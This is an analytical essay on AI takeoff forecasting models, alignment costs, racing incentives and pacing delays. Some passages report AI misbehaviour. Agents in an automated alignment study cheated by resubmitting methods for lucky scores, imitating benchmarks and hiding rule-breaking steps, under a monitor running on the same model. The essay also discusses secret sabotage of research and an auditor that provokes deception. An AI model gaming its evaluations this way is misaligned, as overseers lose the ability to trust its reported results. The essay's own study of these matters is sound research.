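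In an earlier METR study described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain but kept finding more. The study used a single agent run and older models, and better agents may get further before they stall. Even so, the result is a reason for caution, because choosing experiments efficiently and continuing to find new ideas are different abilities, and an acceleration needs both.

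### A speed-up is not yet a self-sustaining loop

METR's doubling seems at first to contradict the calculation that the loop is too weak. In fact a loop that can't sustain itself can still double the speed of progress. Suppose growth in staff and chips would bring one unit of progress a year without any help from AI, and that each unit of progress makes AI useful enough to add another half unit. That half adds a quarter, the quarter adds an eighth, and the total approaches

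1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1/(1 − ½) = 2.

The 9% estimate implies a strength of 0.56, which gives a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. METR's estimate of a doubling is therefore roughly what the calibration predicts once growth has settled down. The close match is partly luck, given the errors in both numbers, but the findings don't conflict.

The distinction matters most if outside inputs stop growing, because progress would then slow down if the loop's strength is below 1, however much AI had been helping, and keep speeding up if it is above 1. A single measurement showing that progress has doubled in speed cannot distinguish these cases, since a loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through that speed as it accelerated. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with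 AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but not on its review of Anthropic's risk report, says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Crossing either threshold would leave safety work less time to keep up, whether or not the loop can sustain itself.

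METR's failure to find a bottleneck over the next year is also compatible with the compute ceiling. The ceiling rises in proportion to research compute, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Companies have not yet seen what happens when labour multiplies and compute doesn't. The ceiling is a serious objection to a software-only explosion lasting through many doublings, but a weak objection to another year or two of fast progress while the chip stock keeps growing.

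Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give different teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, which would measure σ directly but be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI carries out and how the company divides its compute. Regular publication of such figures by several developers would show whether research effort per ECI point is rising towards the threshold, or falling as experiments become the scarce input.

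## How do compute-centred models forecast a takeoff?

AI companies have not published such figures, so compute-centred takeoff models use guesses instead and calculate dates from them. These models go back to Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), which introduced a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

### From chips to a takeoff

Davidson measures AI progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a developer uses ten times as much training compute and algorithms that are twice as efficient, its effective compute is 20 times as large. The framework assumes that AI capability rises continuously with effective compute. Forecasters can then estimate when there will be enough effective compute for AI to do a given job, which is easier than estimating directly when AI will be able to do it.

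Davidson used a method from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" to estimate how much computing power full automation would require. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, Cotra started from the computing power it would take to train a human brain. Davidson also used a lower requirement, for AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value. The ratio between the two requirements is the effective compute gap.

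AI speeds up its own progress while it crosses this gap. Systems that can do a fifth of all jobs earn money, which attracts investment in chips. They also take over some tasks in software and hardware research. The model uses a semi-endogenous equation to calculate how much software efficiency improves, given the total research done by people and AI and the computing power available for experiments. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

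According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from 20% of jobs to all of them, and would be significantly superhuman within another year.

This result depends largely on the size of the gap. Suppose full automation requires a million times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year until AI can do 20% of jobs. The loops then speed up this growth, and by full automation effective compute is growing a thousandfold a year.

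| Effective compute gap | Years until AI can do 20% of jobs | Years from 20% to full automation | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 4 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 10,000-fold | 2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A wider gap makes the takeoff slower but brings full automation forward, because partly capable AI arrives sooner and has longer to help. In this example, there would be three times as much warning even though full automation moves from five years away to three. Someone who hears only the change in date may conclude that there will be less warning.

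Nobody had built either kind of system in 2023, so the size of the gap had to be a judgement. Epoch AI coded the model and ran it on 10,000 random combinations of parameters. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, lets readers enter their own. With Davidson's preferred settings at the time, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

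### GATE and the investment loop

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) embeds the compute-based account of AI development in a model of the whole economy. In Davidson's framework the forecaster supplies much of the path of spending, whereas GATE calculates investment inside the model, subject to adjustment costs, which penalise expanding capital too quickly. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the core of the model is a loop in which investment pays for more computing power, which is used to train and run more capable AI. That AI automates work, which makes further investment worthwhile.

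This loop is very strong. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes growth becoming explosive while the economy reinvests more than a fifth of its annual output in AI, even when it is uncertain how much work AI can ever automate. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges more easily in GATE than they had expected.

In GATE's default scenario, world GDP grows by 23% in 2027, a result highlighted in the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Furman's estimates for late 2026 make that look far too high. The most likely cause is the investment loop, because the extra spending on data centres that he measured was far below a fifth of American GDP. The economist Golub, in *GATE review*, calls the assumptions about adjustment costs and the costs of AI models controversial, though he values having equations that people can argue about. Epoch AI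 lists calibration to real data as unfinished work, so GATE is better for studying how investment and automation interact than for predicting dates.

### A simulation without new chips

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, if progress comes from software alone. The simulation has three main parameters. The first is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves once the automated researchers start work. They put it between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The others are r, the returns to software research, and the distance to the limits of software. Progress slows as software approaches those limits.

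Davidson and Houlden draw these parameters at random many times and count the outcomes. According to Forethought's newsletter on the paper, there is a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in under a year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years does. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with chips and software combined. If each contributed half, achieving three years of total progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software improvement.

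The next table shows how the parameters interact. It uses Jones's equation from the earlier example, with λ set to 1 and efficiency tripling each year before automation. It gives the software progress made in the first year after automation, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 times | 4.2 | 8 | no finite answer after 8 months |
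| 32 times | 8.3 | 32 | no finite answer after 2 months |

With r at 0.8 or 1, the initial speed-up matters most. With r at 1.2 and a speed-up of 8, the equation reaches infinity within the year, so the forecast depends almost entirely on where the limits are.

Those limits are also the least certain part of the simulation. Davidson estimated them by asking people how far AI's efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of its authors accepts that the true range of uncertainty is far wider than the simulation's, which should put more weight on very dramatic explosions. But the estimated limits could also be too high. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman doubts an estimate that extrapolates Chinchilla scaling, a formula relating a language model's performance to its size and training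 data. The extrapolation is equivalent to an ideal brain, no bigger than a honeybee's, learning for a million years.

Even a correct forecast of efficiency gains would be hard to interpret. A version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum reports Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold gain in efficiency would mean 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. That accounts for a factor of 4,000, so the remaining factor of 250 has to represent greater ability. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

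### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a trend in measured abilities instead of a comparison with the brain. Its model starts with the time horizon, METR's measure of task length, and extrapolates it as effective compute grows. The extrapolation runs until AI could replace a developer's whole coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder.

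The second stage adds research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes the human staff obsolete. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. By then, faster coding helps less and less because a shortage of computing power limits experiments, so the speed of this stage depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

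The group summarises this contest in a ratio, b. If only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes b times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months when b is 0.7 and 13 years when b is 1.2. In the December 2025 simulations, the median b was 1.2, but b was below 1 in 38% of them. Takeoff is faster in the full model than in this calculation because computing power and coding also improve. With co-author Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year. He raised this to 30% by judgement, partly because the model omits automated chip production.

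Time horizons proved an unreliable basis for forecasts because the predicted date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier. If it does, the horizon grows faster than exponentially and the automated coder arrives earlier. When Daniel Kokotajlo assumed plain exponential growth instead, the date moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent models, it came forward to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that the parameter for this effect alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project accepted the problem, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

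Kwa's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33. In his notation,

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where S is software efficiency, L human labour, C computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that remain, so when f is 99% each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour. If α is 0.25, research then goes about three times as fast. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows, and never quite reaches 100%.

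In Kwa's sensitivity test, two parameters delay 99% automation most: β, which describes how quickly software gets harder to improve, and the amount of extra effective compute needed to automate more tasks. The second is another form of Davidson's gap. Kwa's range for it implies that going from automating 20% of research tasks to 99% takes between 8,000 and 80 billion times as much effective compute. At his starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so that increase would take between 3.5 and nearly ten years without any help from automation. His median date for 99% automation is 2032, and it would move past 2036 only if both parameters took values that slow progress.

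### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed surprised the AI Futures Project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates that estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

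They responded with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. A trend in the amount of Anthropic's research that AI has automated points to late 2027. They also kept the existing model and discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The remaining simulations give a median date of February 2027, or later if they must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

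After weighing these results, all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The filtered forecast is the least convincing of these, although it comes from the most detailed model. Filtering keeps the rare simulations whose parameters happen to produce fast progress. If the model missed the speed-up because its structure is wrong, the remaining simulations match November for the wrong reasons and may be inaccurate afterwards. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss and reached no strong conclusion. Their straight-line extrapolations avoid this problem, but several rely on data from one company over a short period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The low end of METR's range would also have been much easier to reconcile with the old forecast.

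The project's dates have also moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mostly because the older model handled automated research and its diminishing returns badly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revisions of this size suggest that a single date should have an error bar of several years.

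### The case for slower progress

Ege Erdil is a sceptic who knows these models well. He led the work on GATE and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), he traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the software-only loop. AI would have to make many tenfold improvements in how it uses a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data before the improvements ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence supports a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

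Estimates of r and of the substitution between computing power and researchers are too uncertain to refute Erdil. Epoch AI's work on parallel research gives his doubt some support. A July 2026 report, cited in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after millions of virtual researchers have taken over the research.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that the AI Futures model treats the later step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts in every field, as one more research milestone. People who expect slow progress usually dispute this assumption, because AI may need data from fields outside AI research that nobody can collect quickly. METR's measurements inside Anthropic, however accurate, are not evidence about that step. This seems to be the best objection to the 35–65% forecast,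 but it doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

He also doubts the reported productivity gains. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, because with λ at 0.5 a sevenfold increase in speed is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare its best AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so that figure excludes any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided. The true figure is probably well below seven and somewhat above 1.3.

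### What a date leaves out

In Kwa's equation, a system that secretly sabotages its owners' research does as much research as a loyal one with the same S and C. The equation also reserves no labour or computing power for safety. Davidson and Houlden's parameters describe how fast automated researchers improve software, but not whether the researchers do what they are told. The investment loop in GATE's documentation includes no regulator or safety test. The three stages of the AI Futures model likewise track coding, taste and computing power.

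The forecasts treat the absence of a deliberate slowdown as a condition. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. In Kwa's model and the AI Futures model, the user chooses how computing power and human labour change over time, and can represent a pause by lowering them, as the AI Futures Project has since done for a training delay at Anthropic. But the user has to decide on the pause, because nothing in the equations makes developers stop when a test goes badly or governments intervene after an accident.

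Despite these omissions, the dates are useful for safety planning because they give a rough deadline if nobody intervenes. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and work starts in December 2026. Even Erdil, the sceptic, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, so on his numbers the safeguard has about a one-in-five chance of arriving too late. On Kokotajlo's numbers, it is more likely than not to be late. Both would presumably want work on it to start now, and both told Patel that society needs a plan. They would disagree more about a ten-year programme to train new safety researchers, which makes good sense with a median of 2040 but very little if superintelligence arrives in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, sensibly concludes that a plan should work if the crucial events happen in 2027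 and still work if they take longer.

Planners also need to know that the models' dates refer only to the arrival of capabilities. Mowshowitz distinguishes this from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. People could pass that point before AI can do every job, if they have already handed it their security and research. They could also keep control for years after a superhuman AI researcher exists, if its aims match theirs or they have confined it well.

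Finally, the forecast date is hard to check if people act on it. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to persuade companies and governments to pause. If a pause happens, 2027 may end without a superhuman AI researcher, and that alone will not show whether the model was wrong or the pause caused the delay.

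## How does the cost of making AI safe change the speed of a takeoff?

A forecaster can add safety work to a growth model with one extra parameter, but the result depends on the form that work takes as well as the amount needed. Safety work might use a fixed share of research effort, add a fixed delay after each improvement, or require a kind of labour that AI can't supply.

### Three forms of alignment cost

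Take the earlier example of Jones's equation in which β is 0.8, λ is 1 and computing power is fixed. Efficiency, A, starts at 1 and at first triples every year. If R is research effort, then

dA/dt = ln 3 × R × A^0.2

AI does all the research, so R equals A when safety costs nothing, and a thousandfold gain takes 3.4 years.

Suppose a developer permanently gives 30% of its research effort to safety. R is then 0.7 × A, everything happens 0.7 times as fast, and the thousandfold gain takes 3.4/0.7 = 4.9 years. Progress still accelerates, because moving effort to safety doesn't change r. The equation still reaches infinity, but after 6.5 years instead of 4.6. If λ were 0.5, losing 30% of the effort would lengthen every duration by a fifth instead of 43%.

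Suppose instead that the developer stops research for three months after each doubling of efficiency to check the new system. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024, so the checks add 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 years, for a total of 5.9 years. Research takes seven months for the first doubling but only two for the tenth, by which point the check takes longer than the research. Eventually research takes almost no time, but because of the check, the time per doubling, which Ord calls the generation time, can never fall below three months, so efficiency can never grow more than 16-fold a year.

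That floor disappears if the checks get faster. If each took 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many would take only 2.5 years in total, and the equation would reach infinity after about seven years.

Checking that only people can do has a much larger effect. Let H be the amount of human checking, and combine it with AI research in a CES function that gives checking a weight of 0.2:

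R = (0.8 × A^ρ + 0.2 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, so R = 1/(0.8/A + 0.2/H). If H stays at 1, R also starts at 1. As A grows, the first term in the denominator vanishes and R approaches 1/0.2 = 5. Research effort can therefore never exceed five times its starting level, however many AI researchers there are. Putting this R into the equation and integrating gives the time needed to reach any level of A:

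t = [4 × (1 − A^(−0.2)) + 0.25 × (A^0.8 − 1)] / ln 3

A thousandfold gain in A takes about 60 years, and progress never accelerates. At the start, a 1% rise in A raises research effort by 0.8%, which is just enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. After that, the same rise adds less effort, so growth in A slows to about 2% a year by the time A reaches 1,000.

| Alignment cost | 10-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain | 1,000,000-fold gain |
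|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 30% of research effort | 2.4 years | 4.9 years | 6.1 years |
| Three-month check per doubling | 2.5 years | 5.9 years | 9.2 years |
| Human checking (weight 0.2, σ = 0.5) | 2.6 years | 60 years | 14,000 years |

All three costs delay the tenfold gain by almost the same amount, less than a year. Measuring how much safety work slows a company down today is therefore not enough to tell whether the slowdown would matter later.

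The figure of 60 years depends heavily on the assumptions about checking. If σ is 0.8, the ceiling on effort rises from 5 to 625 and the thousandfold gain takes ten years. If σ stays at 0.5 but people get better tools and do ten times as much checking, the same gain takes a little over eight years. Nobody has measured σ for this kind of work. No company would wait the 14,000 years in the last column. Long before then it would hire more checkers, hand the checking to AI, or stop checking.

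### When checking is the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model of the economy around human checking in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They criticise most economists for assuming that cheap machine output translates directly into value. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the fall in the cost of verifying the result is limited by people's time and by how long it takes to find out whether something worked. The "measurability gap" is their term for the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

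The costs of automation and verification divide tasks into four zones. AI can safely take over tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify. Other tasks are hard to automate but affordable to verify, and some are both hard to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". They think ease of verification explains which AI products caught on early, since a person can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds but needs much longer to check a months-long project.

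Suppose an AI system can write an engineering report for $10, and an expert who charges $100 an hour needs five hours to check it. Making the AI free would cut the total cost from $510 to $500, while skipping the check would cut it to $10. A company will skip the check if it expects to bear less than $500 of the damage from mistakes, even if the damage to everyone else is far larger. Catalini and colleagues call the harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because output that looks good on every measure may still not be what people wanted.

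They also expect human checking to become scarcer. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating entry-level jobs reduces the supply of future experts. Meanwhile, today's experts are paid to turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. In the worked example, the ceiling on research effort is H/0.2, so halving H would lower it from 5 to 2.5.

The model assumes much of its main result. If verification is tied to human time and automation is not, the gap between them must widen. But some verification isn't tied to human time, since a computer can check a formal proof or measure whether a program runs faster. Using AI to check AI would weaken the constraint further. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because systems with similar training tend to miss the same errors. That is a good reason to distrust one AI system's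 approval of a similar system's work, but it is less clear that AI can't help a person check ten times as much.

Catalini and colleagues say that society's capacity to verify AI output strictly caps the value AI can produce, but they also expect companies to deploy unverified AI because doing so is profitable. Both claims can be true only if the cap applies to output people can rely on, rather than to all output. This distinction is crucial for a takeoff because human checking slows AI progress only where somebody insists on it. Where nobody does, the no-cost row of the table applies, and the alignment cost appears later as damage.

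### Racing for speed

Whether anybody insists on checking depends partly on competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays its AGI but lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe ("doom" in the paper). Because the companies choose the share they spend on safety, s, it is a result of the model instead of a number the modeller picks.

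Adding companies reduces safety, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Each company shifts part of its budget towards speed to keep up with the others, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous.

The earlier equation suggests that lowering s affects the danger more than the timing. With λ at 1, a thousandfold gain requires a fixed amount of research on algorithms, whatever the value of s. By the time the company has done that research, it has done s/(1 − s) times as much research on safety. If competition pushes s from 30% to 10%, the gain takes 3.8 years instead of 4.9, about a fifth less time. But the ratio of safety research to algorithm research falls from 0.43 to 0.11, so the company has done only about a quarter as much safety research when it reaches the gain.

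Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the company that achieves it, yet companies still race. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it safely, every company loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival builds it instead, the company gains nothing and still faces the same risk of catastrophe, for an expected value of −0.4 × 200 = −80. The company therefore races, because an expected loss of 20 is better than one of 80. With these invented numbers, the expected value of building AGI turns negative once the risk passes one in three, and the critical number of companies is the number at which competition pushes the risk that high.

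Dziuda gives the same reasoning in an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. The school suggests that this reasoning explains why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while also spending billions on the race. A rule that binds everybody would relieve them of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, provides some direct evidence of that pressure. It describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

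In this model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, so restricting computing power always delays it. But whether the restriction makes AGI more or less dangerous when it arrives depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer, because companies use some of them for safety. A cap on chips might then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Mergers, a cautious public project, and credible commitments by a company to go slowly can help in some circumstances. If a company's rivals believe its commitment, they slow down too.

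These results are theoretical, and they assume that safety and speed compete for the same money. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition has pushed companies towards more alignment, because the pressure to release new models also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Its main example is Petri, an AI auditor that holds realistic conversations with another model and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model scores the results, and a company can then train its models to improve their scores. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called it the first alignment metric the company could "hill-climb on". Misalignment scores fell sharply at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI during 2025 while capabilities rose, though Rinehart says xAI was an exception.

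In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes another way competition can help. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the employers they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. He still calls the race to the bottom "very real".

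Rinehart is right that some spending on alignment pays for itself. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about having finished a job, so fixing that makes the product better as well as safer, and the true cost may be negative. But customers reward only the safety they can observe. They can't tell whether a model would sabotage research if it had the chance, and a company that spent a year ruling this out would have nothing extra to show them. The falling scores are good evidence about behaviour that audits can provoke, but Rinehart says the trend is not guaranteed to hold as capabilities increase. So the race model probably describes safety work against rare or future failures quite well, but its predictions about work on everyday failures are much too pessimistic.

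### Does safety research speed up too?

A developer that devotes a constant 30% of its effort to safety gets more safety research as AI improves, because a thousandfold rise in efficiency lets it run a thousand times as many AI safety researchers on the same chips. If these AIs are as useful for safety research as others are for capabilities research, safety can keep pace however fast the takeoff is. Otherwise, the same 30% provides less and less protection relative to the growing danger.

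The best evidence that automated researchers can be useful comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, got a score from a separate evaluator, and tried again. The agents reduced all ten failures without much loss of the models' general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

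Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The human ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, before the cost of training, while the people were paid $150.

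Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. A fairer reading is that the agents don't need better ideas than people if they can test 150 of them in two days. The 30 further runs that Chen and colleagues started from human ideas did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

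An earlier experiment at Anthropic had a similar result. Nine agents recovered 97% of the performance that a model loses when it learns from poor supervision instead of correct answers. This took a combined 800 hours of research and cost about $18,000.

Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and some built training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. The true rate may be higher because the monitor that approved the agents' code ran on the same model as the agents, the arrangement Catalini and colleagues warn about.

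These experiments all had a number to optimise. Much of safety research has no such number, because it concerns how systems that do not yet exist will behave. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can judge research that has no score. They had a model write proposals for safety research, asked ten safety researchers to rate them, and kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. The other leading models, including the more recent Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, scored no better than chance, with some as low as 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

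The benchmark is a shaky measure of judgement, since the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and filtered for confidence. Some of the models' failures also look correctable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to, and removing that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on 18 of the pairs. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Baig and colleagues have shown that AI can't yet replace an experienced safety researcher's judgement, but a large improvement in the next generation of models would not be very surprising.

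Until AI can supply judgement, the need for it will limit progress in safety research. If judgement matters as much as measurable work and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in measurable work alone would not quite double total research output.

Capabilities research needs judgement too, so this alone does not show that safety would fall behind. But mistakes in safety research can take longer to discover. A researcher who misjudges an idea for making models more capable finds out when the next model is no better, while one who wrongly believes that a method will keep a superhuman system honest may find out only when the system is in use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such mistakes could lead to safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically wrong, even if the AIs doing the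 research are not trying to sabotage it. Automation will therefore probably speed up the repair of known failures about as much as it speeds up capabilities research, but help less with deciding whether a new kind of system is safe to use. Where that decision needs human experts, the alignment cost takes the form in the last row of the table.

### What six weeks are worth

At the end of November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months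 apart.

The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its takeoff model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's people and agents keep looking for better algorithms during the delay, and the next model benefits from what they find. This estimate is compatible with Amodei's "very substantial", because he is describing how much of its lead a company gives up, while the takeoff model estimates when dangerous capabilities arrive.

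A delay slows a takeoff more if it restricts the use of AI to develop better AI. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

| Wait before each new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
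| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These are the median delays that Lifland gives, and the 60-day figure assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. The total delay is longer than one wait because each generation of AI starts helping later, which makes the next one late as well. It is still far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes pacing could provide, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

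The thousandfold example behaves the same way. If research never stops but AI researchers always run on software that is three months old, the thousandfold gain takes about 4.8 years, compared with 3.4 years with no wait and 5.9 years if research stops for every check. Using old software instead of stopping also removes the cap of one doubling a quarter, so growth keeps getting faster, though it never becomes infinite.

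In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a fixed period of safety testing before a company may use any new version of a model internally, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The author rejects a stricter rule that would also block training of the next version, partly because algorithms would improve in the meantime and the eventual jump would be bigger.

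The estimate of two to three days leaves out the purpose of the delay. If Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, or to find a flaw in how the next model is trained, the world is safer when dangerous capabilities arrive, even if the date has hardly moved. A model that outputs only a date doesn't measure this benefit, so its result is the same whether the engineers spend the six weeks on safety or do no work.

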